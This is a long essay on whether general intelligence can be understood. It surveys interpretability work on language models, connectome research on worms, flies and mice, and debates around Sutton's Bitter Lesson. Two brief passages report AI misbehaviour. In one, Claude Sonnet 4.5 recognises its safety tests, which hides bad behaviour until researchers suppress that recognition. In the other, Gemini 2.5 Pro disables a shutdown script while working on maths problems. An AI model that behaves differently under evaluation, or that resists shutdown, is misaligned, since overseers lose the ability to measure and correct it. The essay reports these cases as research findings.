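In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features to follow a model's computation from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to do the work of the model's ordinary units, which gave them a substitute model built from features. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to every later one and draw the result as a graph.

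In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest commercial model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". To check this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

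The model sometimes planned its rhymes before writing a line. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. To add numbers, the model used one path to work out the last digit and another to estimate the size of the result, which is not the method taught in school.

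These are real discoveries about a commercial product, but they cover very little of it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In tests on a smaller model, the best substitute chose the same next word as the original only half the time. The tests left out words the original had predicted with great confidence, which are easier to match. To study a particular prompt, the researchers make up the difference with a correction they cannot interpret. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

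A graph for a single word can have millions of connections. Removing the unimportant ones often still leaves tens of thousands, which the researchers group by hand into a diagram of a few boxes. They describe the complexity behind even simple answers as their most consistent finding.

### Lower ambitions and simpler networks

By then, enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had begun to fade. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on them, and assessed them in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had expected a detector built from their features, such as one for harmful requests, to hold up better than other detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. The team still considered them useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

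A cruder method had meanwhile solved a practical problem. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour in the model's safety tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not have to understand the rest of the model to do this, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on the result.

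The DeepMind team therefore gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and turned to problems where it can measure progress. Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work on the addition network, presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). According to Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

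Nanda's judgement carries weight because few people have better reasons to hope for the opposite. But the decision was about priorities. The team expects very capable AI fairly soon, wants results before then, and says it cannot rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time. A commenter on the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives no reason to expect that the research will produce a comparable theory.

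Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the networks themselves easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, up to 999 out of every 1,000, so that each unit had only a few connections. For 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality.

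One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the network that does this has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and attention carries this information to the end of the text.

Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 symbols give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested the model and found that it made this mistake. They had predicted the failure from the mechanism, which nobody managed to do for the Go program KataGo.

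Gao and colleagues think models made readable in this way are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best ones, and they have not yet managed to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

### A shared workspace

Most of these studies explain how a model does one particular thing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates a more general feature of how Anthropic's models are organised. It draws on global workspace theory, which says that the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and that people become aware of something when it enters a shared space that all these systems can use.

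For every word in the vocabulary, the team calculated which change in the model's activity would make it more likely to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. They could then see which words the model was ready to use at any moment, even if it never wrote them. For example, "halfway" and "done" appeared in these readings while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five.

Only a few such words are strongly active at once, and they seem to matter for reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this part of the activity, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. The team also trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when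 the team removed the corresponding words from the workspace.

The comparison with the brain is limited because information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each new word, without the loops that the theory describes in the brain. The method finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are unreadable. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, questioned the team while the work was under way, and their questions partly prompted some of the later findings.

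If other laboratories confirm this result, it will be the most relevant so far to the understanding claim, because it describes a principle that applies to many tasks. However, it shows where a model keeps its intermediate results but not how the model computes them.

### Letting AI systems do the work

An experienced person needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from one of Anthropic's graphs, and longer to check it. At that rate, nobody will analyze a whole model by hand, so researchers have started using language models to read the graphs.

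In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what individual units of the older model GPT-2 responded to. They gave GPT-4 passages marked with one unit's activity, and it wrote a short description. They then tested the description by having GPT-4 predict the unit's activity in other passages from the description alone. Only a little over 1,000 of about 307,000 units received a description that predicted their activity well.

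The sparse networks may suit this approach better. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) aim to find out what single weights do across all the training text, because a part that does one thing in a test may do something else elsewhere. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes an automated procedure that uses language models to do this.

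Automation could remove the shortage of labour, but it would not settle the understanding claim, which is about what people can state. An AI system might correctly describe every weight in a large model and still leave people with billions of descriptions to read. It would also have to find the general principles and explain them.

### From the parts to the whole

Yudkowsky and Soares use the small addition network as evidence that intelligence is understandable. If Anyone Builds It also mentions that researchers found that some models say 9.11 is greater than 9.9 because they treat the numbers as dates. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people can't yet explain much beyond this, but argue that models work too reliably in too many areas for their success to be chance, so there must be reasons to find.

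The addition network shows that training does not always produce an incomprehensible tangle. Nobody programmed trigonometry into the network, but researchers found it there. The pressure that removed the network's memorised answers also acts on larger networks, so they too may contain compact methods for problems that have them.

Getting from there to general intelligence is much harder. The addition network has fewer than 250,000 weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. More importantly, Nanda and colleagues knew from the start exactly what their network computed and could test it on every possible question, so they could tell when they had finished. Nobody has an equally exact definition of general intelligence, or even of good conversation. The published successes are also selected cases. Gao and colleagues hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own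 examples a biased sample.

Explaining each part of a network does not by itself explain the whole, either. Anthropic's substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, which can form about 450 trillion pairs. The features in most pairs probably don't interact, but correctly labeling all 30 million would not show which ones do. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, sometimes against each other. Soares granted in 2015 that general intelligence consists of faculties and their interactions, and researchers have made much less progress on the interactions.

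People may not need all the parts. If intelligence is like fire, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a few principles like the workspace might be enough. Higher-level explanations can already be very useful. The DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was working through a set of maths problems. They read the reasoning the model had written out and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They found the cause and the remedy without examining the model's weights. But their explanation assumes that the model can read instructions, notice that they conflict and act on one of them, and a theory of general intelligence would have to explain those abilities.

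## Recovering the algorithm from a nervous system

Interpretability researchers can read every number in the networks they study. Alan Turing (1950) considered an investigator who sees only a machine's inputs and outputs. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and thought that even a thousand years would be too short. At one reply every two seconds, an investigator could collect about 16 billion replies in that time, fewer than two for every million possible inputs.

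Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He replied that a failed search for laws of behaviour does not prove there are none, since the same search could fail on a small computer. He was not trying to show that brains are too hard to understand.

*The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) turned Turing's example into an argument about neuroscience, now known as Turing's Wager. If nobody could work out a small program in a thousand years, a complete mathematical description of the brain should take far longer. One objection is that neuroscientists can record inside the brain, while Turing's investigator sees only replies. Computers can also test thousands of candidate equations a second.

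Thwaites and his co-authors accept that both help, but they think there are far too many candidates to test. Even 1,000 bits of storage have about 10³⁰¹ possible contents, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For many abilities, nobody has a candidate. Cambridge maintains a database of equations that describe brain processes, and its most requested search terms include "morality" and "ego", which no one has described with an equation.

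The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because scientists don't find laws by checking every possible equation. Turing may also have picked an unusually hard case. If his program scrambled digits like a cipher, similar inputs would have produced unrelated outputs, whereas the brain usually responds similarly to a slightly dimmer light. His example does show that a procedure can be very hard to infer from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show how much an investigator would learn by looking inside.

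### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the start of three video games and analysed the transistors' switching as if it were the firing of neurons.

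They knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and repeats the cycle. An instruction might tell it to add two numbers, which it does with a row of small circuits that each produce a sum and a carry. Those circuits consist of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Computer science students learn all of this, but the methods of neuroscience did not uncover it:

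| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not explain how it computes |
| Jamming one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that every game needed, and 186 that only one game needed | The 186 do simple jobs such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
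| Comparing a transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples they examined have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Some real influences between parts of the chip | The method missed other influences that certainly exist |
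| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals reveal little about how the chip carries out instructions |

The comparison is a bit unfair to neuroscience. Jonas and Kording watched the games only as they started up, and could not choose which instructions the chip was executing. They say that jamming transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains, whose neurons behave partly at random and have far more inputs. But most of these differences make the chip easier to understand than a brain, so the poor results are still worrying. Biologists in other fields have since taken the study's warning seriously. *A dynamical perspective* (2024) compares the study of how genes regulate one another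 to the microprocessor problem.

Jonas and Kording also thought that better theories would have helped. Had they known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

### An adder in the fly brain

Neuroscientists looked for something like an adder in the fruit fly and found it. A fly needs to know which way it is facing, even in the dark. In the 1990s, theorists studying rats had suggested how neurons could keep track of an animal's direction.

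In a simplified model, eight groups of neurons form a ring, one for every 45° of direction. Each group excites its neighbours and suppresses the rest, so only one patch of the ring is active at a time, and its position represents the animal's heading. Two more sets of neurons move the patch one place at a time, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and each is active only while the animal turns in that direction. If the patch is at 315° and the animal turns 90° clockwise, the patch moves two places, past 0° to 45°, which is the same clock arithmetic that the addition network uses.

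In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched such a patch move around a ring of neurons in the brains of walking flies. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second patch elsewhere on the ring, and the first one disappeared, as the theory predicts. Maps of the fly's wiring also contain the shifted connections that the theory requires. The brain claim is therefore well supported for this one small ability. As with dopamine, people already had an algorithm in mind before they looked for it in the brain.

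### A worm with 302 neurons

Nobody has a theory like this for most of what a nervous system does, so some researchers want to record everything and build a complete model. The natural place to start is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* traces connectomics to 1986, when researchers published most of the worm's connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, but forty years later nobody has a complete working model of the animal.

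Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) explain in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that the map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong or fast the connections are. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that travel outside these connections. As a result, the wiring predicts the worm's neural activity poorly. The wiring also varies somewhat from worm to worm.

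Researchers cannot fill the gaps by watching the worm, because many different combinations of neural properties produce the same behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, ran into this problem. It built good models of the muscles and of how the worm swims, but had far too little data about the neurons.

Newer experiments supply some of that data. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from those expected from the wiring. Haspel and colleagues point out that such measurements give only the average effect of one neuron on another and don't show what happens when several act together.

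They therefore propose to stimulate all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons and fit a function to each neuron that predicts its output from its inputs. They estimate that this would take about 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, such as 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That seems feasible, but the plan leaves out learning, the part that matters most for general intelligence, because recordings this short can't capture it.

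The same approach would not work on people. A neuron in the human cortex has around 10,000 inputs, which form about 50 million pairs, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons. Haspel and his co-authors accept that direct measurement looks infeasible at this scale. They hope that experiments on worms will teach researchers to predict what a neuron does from a map that also records its molecules, so that such a map would be enough for larger brains.

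### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, a map of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that correcting the first version by hand had taken 33 person-years. Researchers used two models, published in *Nature* at about the same time, to test how much such a map can explain about how a brain works.

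Philip Shiu and colleagues used very simple neurons that add up their inputs, gradually lose the total, and fire when it passes a threshold. Suppose a neuron loses half its total at every step and fires at 10. With an input of 6 per step, it reaches 6, then 9, then 10.5, and fires. With an input of 4, it never gets past 8. According to Mineault, the model included little else. All neurons had the same properties, and the strength of a connection was its number of synapses (the contact points between two neurons) multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. The strength was positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits.

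When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The team also checked predictions by activating neurons in live flies. The result is impressive for such a crude model, and better than the worm's history gave reason to expect. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, and the model has no hunger, memory or ability to learn.

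Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion. They took the connections among 64 cell types from the connectome and found the unknown properties by training the network to detect motion in videos. The model's neurons then behaved much like the real neurons recorded in 26 earlier studies, though the team hadn't used those recordings in training. Wiring and task together seem to determine much of what these cells do. The match between convolutional networks and monkeys' brains is weaker evidence of this kind, because those networks' connections didn't come from a monkey's brain.

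### The fly "upload" and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross believed the video showed the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that calls for clear success criteria in brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed that the company had uploaded a fly.

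Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), supports a much smaller claim. The company connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. It used a few neurons to control steering and speed, and set by hand how strongly they affected the body. Signals from the eyes had hardly any effect on what the fly did. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs, so the brain model could help select a movement but did not generate the leg movements needed to walk.

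Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed how little a walking fly proves. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes their preprint, which connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly. They trained an additional network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the procedure for walking must have come from the training. (The Transmitter says that Eon also used this kind of training to join brain and body, which does not quite fit Eon's own account.)

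A better test would be to look for known mechanisms inside the model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks, for example, whether Eon's simulated brain shows the moving patch of activity in the compass ring. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its fly simulation gives little reason to expect it to succeed.

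Later in 2026, researchers released the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). It includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the legs. People online soon posted demonstrations of "the fly" playing *Doom* and trading Bitcoin. Mineault looked at the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. In some of them, a flexible trained program produced the behaviour and the connectome was irrelevant to it.

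### A cubic millimetre of mouse and a whole human brain

In the mid-2010s IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called MICrONS to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and use them to transform machine learning. The teams recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos, then sliced up the same tissue and mapped more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

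The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. One paper found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even across brain areas. Artificial networks trained on a simple task developed the same tendency, and removing these connections harmed their performance more than removing random ones. Another presented a network that predicts how the mouse's neurons respond to new kinds of video.

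These are substantial discoveries, and the wiring rule is a principle people can state. But the rule is far from an algorithm for seeing, and leading AI systems still use transformers and the familiar weight update. So far machine learning has done more for MICrONS than the reverse, since the teams relied on it to trace the neurons and predict their activity. The predictive model is another trained network that someone would have to explain.

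In 2009 Henry Markram made a bolder promise, that a human brain could be built in ten years. Four years later the European Commission awarded €1 billion to his Human Brain Project, whose explicit aim, as Thwaites and colleagues describe it, was an accurate mathematical model of the brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing how the project was run, and it had to reduce its ambitions. By the time it ended in 2023 it had received about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and computing tools that other researchers use, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

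Henry Markram's 2009 forecast that a human brain could be simulated within ten years was badly wrong. There was reason to doubt it at the time, because nobody had faithfully simulated even the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans. The failure is more limited evidence about whether anyone will eventually succeed, because his project lacked data that better instruments may one day provide.

### Why a simulation is not yet an explanation

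Even a perfect simulation of a nervous system would leave much of the work of recovering its algorithm undone. Jonas and Kording started with a perfect simulation of a microprocessor, which ran games and gave the state of every transistor, but they still could not work out from it the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

Haspel and colleagues count simulating a nervous system as one kind of understanding, but they also want to experiment on the simulation to explain the nervous system's activity in terms such as memory and decision-making. A perfect digital worm would put neuroscientists in roughly the position of today's interpretability researchers, who have complete access to a system but still have to find its procedures. That would be a great improvement on neuroscientists' present position. *OpenWorm* (2014) discusses a version of Turing's imitation game as one way to judge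 models of the worm. This would be a reasonable test of behaviour, but a model with the wrong mechanism could pass it.

The explanation of the compass ring covers what the patch of activity represents, why a fly needs it and which connections move it. It lets people predict, without running a simulation, what will happen if someone creates a second patch. An engineer could also use the method in a robot with no neurons.

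Researchers have explained very few parts of any nervous system this well. All of this work starts from real nervous systems, so it tests the brain claim more directly than anything else in the record. Its clearest successes concern small circuits and simple behaviour, and no machine has yet gained an important new ability from a copied connectome. Mapping techniques have carried over from worms to flies to mice, but explanations transfer less easily. For example, knowing how the compass works does not explain how a fly decides when to eat.

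Flies may also be a misleadingly easy case. Mineault points out that their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A complete map of a person's cortex might therefore resemble the weights of a trained network, most of which nobody can interpret. Jonas and Kording also worried in 2017 that if the brain learns anything like artificial networks do, it may be just as hard to understand.

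## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares all the cases on the four questions from the first section. Handling objects has its own row because machines are much worse at it than at seeing. In the last two rows, unlike in the others, researchers started with a system that already had an ability and tried to explain that ability.

| Case | Did machines reach the ability? | Did the method come from analysing how people do it? | Can people state how it works? | Did the method carry over? |
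|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, proofs and board games | Yes, often beyond human level | Largely for GPS, hardly for the strongest programs | Yes for GPS and Deep Blue, only in part for AlphaZero | Yes, but each game needs new training |
| Naming objects in photographs | Yes | Partly, from studies of cats' brains | The learning rule, and some of what the network learns | Yes, widely |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Not reliably | No | The learning rule | Across tasks and robots, but the skill is fragile |
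| Learning from reward | In many games, but not with an animal's flexibility | Largely, from animals | Yes, in one line | Yes, widely |
| Common sense | Mostly, in writing | Yes for Cyc, no for language models | Yes for Cyc, no for language models | Hardly for Cyc, widely for language models |
| Language | Yes, though unreliably | No | The learning rule | Further than any other method |
| Explaining trained networks | The networks already had it | Does not apply | Fully for clock arithmetic, in fragments for language models | The tools did, the explanations seldom |
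| Explaining nervous systems | No important new ability so far | Does not apply | Yes for a fly's compass, no for most behaviour | The mapping techniques did, the explanations seldom |

### Performance without explanation

Machines have acquired most of the abilities in the first six rows, but researchers seldom achieved this by analysing how people do the task. When they did begin with such an analysis, as with GPS and Cyc, the programs remained weak or narrow, and the later programs that did better worked differently.

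Explanation has usually lagged behind performance. People can explain GPS and Cyc completely, but only fragments of the far more capable language models. Deep Blue is an exception, since it beat the world champion and its designers knew how it worked. Researchers eventually explained the network that learned clock arithmetic, but nobody knows whether they will be able to explain the large models.

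Reward learning is the main exception to both patterns. Its method came largely from the study of animals, fits on one line, and works on many tasks. It may be so easy to state because it is only a rule for learning and leaves the details of each task to experience. The fly's compass is another exception, because theorists described the mechanism before anyone saw it, but tracking a direction is a much simpler job.

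The methods that carried over best were also learning methods and network architectures rather than solutions to particular tasks. The best systems in each of the first six rows now rely on networks trained with much the same weight update. These six cases are therefore closer to one discovery that researchers applied six times, with different data and rewards, than to six separate discoveries.

### The Bitter Lesson

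Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Andrew Barto, thinks the falling price of computation explains much of this history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He says researchers like to build in what they know about a task, which always helps at first but later stops helping or even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from search and learning on a larger scale. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because computers improve little during one project but enormously over decades.

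Besides chess, Go and vision, Sutton cites a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, with probabilities for which state comes next and which sounds each state produces. He says these statistical methods won.

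The essay fits the rows on language and common sense best. *The Dot and the Swarm*, a 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, adds a recent example. Its author, who teaches managers, had expected that people would need to design carefully how groups of AI agents divide up their work. He now says he was wrong, because the models learned to organise the work themselves.

Chess fits the pattern less well. Deep Blue searched on a huge scale, but it also used thousands of hand-chosen features and the advice of grandmasters. GPS fits even less well, because it was a general search method and still failed to scale. Faster hardware would have helped it only a little, because its search space grew exponentially. In chess, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two half-moves further ahead with plain minimax. Alpha-beta pruning, a human idea, doubles that to about four if the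 moves are perfectly ordered.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reads the essay in a way that allows for this. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he takes its lesson to be that researchers should look for techniques that use computation effectively and at scale, rather than simply use more of it. This reading is more plausible, but it leaves people with a great deal to work out.

### Where the human knowledge went

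The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that people still supply knowledge, only in a different place. They choose the network's design, and they collect and label the training examples. For instance, a network for self-driving cars misread a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Someone could build this ability into the network, or collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge.

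He is right that people do much of the work. They labelled the photographs in ImageNet, steered the robots whose movements the policies copy, and wrote the text that language models train on. But one of his examples no longer holds. Convolution builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he thought that making a network learn this would take an absurd amount of computation. A year later, vision transformers trained on enough images matched convolutional networks without having the assumption built in.

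Brooks also complained that Sutton ignored how much power computation uses. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts and a human brain 20. A commenter on his post thought both men were right, and that the difficulty is building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. Convolution builds in knowledge of this kind. It rules out networks that detect edges in only one corner of an image, and for a long time this helped a great deal.

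Sutton objects to building what people have discovered into AI systems, and wants researchers to build in ways of discovering things instead. Another complaint, made in KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), is that he seems to imply that insights from neuroscience, mathematics and psychology are useless for progress in AI. That does not follow from his position, and his own work on reward learning is the best counterexample.

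The essay is therefore both encouraging and discouraging for the understanding claim. Sutton expects people to find general methods of learning that they can state. But he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to stop looking for simple accounts of them. Lillicrap and Kording reached a similar view about trained networks. Sutton's evidence is mainly that hand-built contents performed worse than learned ones, which does not prove that nobody can explain the learned ones afterwards. The clock-arithmetic network had learned something compact, though its task was also unusually compact.

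### Sutton on language models

Many people regard language models as the best confirmation of the Bitter Lesson, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* calls every neural network an example of it. Sutton is less sure. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he says that language models use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to a more general one.

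His three main objections are that the models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, that they have no goal that would make one answer better than another, and that they do not learn from what happens to them in use. The objection about learning in use still largely holds. The one about goals is weaker because developers now reward models for solving problems with checkable answers.

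Sutton seems to accept part of this. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he criticizes models that cannot evaluate their own output, but thinks systems that can, including AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code, are capable of true discovery. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In 2026 he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

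His position exposes a weakness in the lesson. If language models keep improving, people can credit general methods and computation, and if something overtakes them, people can blame the human knowledge in their training text. Because the lesson fits either outcome, it is not much use for predicting which will happen. Sutton told Patel that it is an observation about the past seventy years and need not hold for the next seventy. He also said, much as Brooks had, that when networks generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did.

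### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. The writer Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

One explanation is that critics raise the standard once a machine meets it. Sutton recalls that many chess researchers dismissed Deep Blue's victory as "brute force" and said that people did not play that way. That difference mattered for the claim about the brain, but it was no reason to deny that the machine could play. Sutton can sound similar himself. When Patel mentioned that models had won gold at the mathematical olympiad, he answered that maths problems are different, because solving them is more like planning than like learning how the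 physical world works. He may be right about the difference, but hardly anyone considered olympiad problems an easy case before machines could solve them.

The other explanation is that each success shows the task needed less intelligence than people had thought. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. By 1996, after Deep Blue had won a first game against Kasparov, he had concluded that chess does not require deep thought, much as flying does not require flapping wings. He admitted that his theory had been wrong, so he was not changing the standard to protect it.

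Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives a general version of this argument. She warns against assuming that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. She also notes that a test named after "reading comprehension" may measure only a limited part of that skill. But such judgements can date quickly. She listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year.

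The number of successes in the record depends on which explanation is right. Machines have succeeded in five of the table's first six rows, though counting reward learning as a success is somewhat generous. Someone who thinks that board games and photographs never required much intelligence would remove those two rows, leaving three successes out of four. Someone who removes every ability that machines have acquired is left with none out of one, but this method would always give zero successes because it excludes them all.

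It is fairer to ask what else the machine can do. Deep Blue could play chess and almost nothing else, so Hofstadter was right to conclude that chess can be separated from the rest of intelligence. It is much harder to say the same of a language model's abilities, because one model can translate, program and explain a joke.

The AI effect may also distort judgements about explanation. Joseph Weizenbaum observed in his 1966 paper on ELIZA that a program's magic crumbles once its workings are explained, because people then see a collection of procedures that anyone can understand. A complete account of general intelligence would probably disappoint people in the same way, but their disappointment would not be evidence that the account had left something out.

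### Do the solved parts add up?

Counting these successes as progress towards general intelligence assumes that the abilities were parts of it. But the divisions between those abilities come largely from how researchers organised their work. Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes how a field turns a human ability, such as seeing or talking, into a separate problem with its own data and its own contest for accuracy. He doubts that the resulting programs can be combined into a mind, because the brain handles all these tasks with the same basic circuitry. This exaggerates the brain's uniformity, since the cerebellum, for example, is wired very differently from the cortex. But he is right that a better score in vision need not help integrate vision with language.

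Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether intelligence has parts. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) recounts that Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904, alongside specific abilities for particular tasks, while Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities in 1938, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed. Later psychologists combined the two ideas in a hierarchy, with specific abilities below general ones. These theories explain why some people score higher than others. An ability that everyone had to exactly the same degree would not show up in those differences, even if all thinking depended on it, so they don't give engineers a list of parts to build.

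Sutton told Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface". If he is right, the table gives too much weight to chess and conversation and too little to the abilities squirrels have. But language models can do mathematics, which squirrels can't, even though the models can't climb a tree, so language seems to matter more than he allows.

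Even if the abilities are real parts, something has to join them. A robot may recognise a kettle, know that kettles hold water, and be able to grip a handle. To make tea, it also has to notice that this kettle is empty and realise that this matters now. The same gap appears in several rows of the table. People had to describe each puzzle for GPS, choose the states for temporal-difference learning, and set up the contexts for Cyc. In all three cases, researchers had a clear method for what to do once someone had worked out what kind of situation it was and what was relevant.

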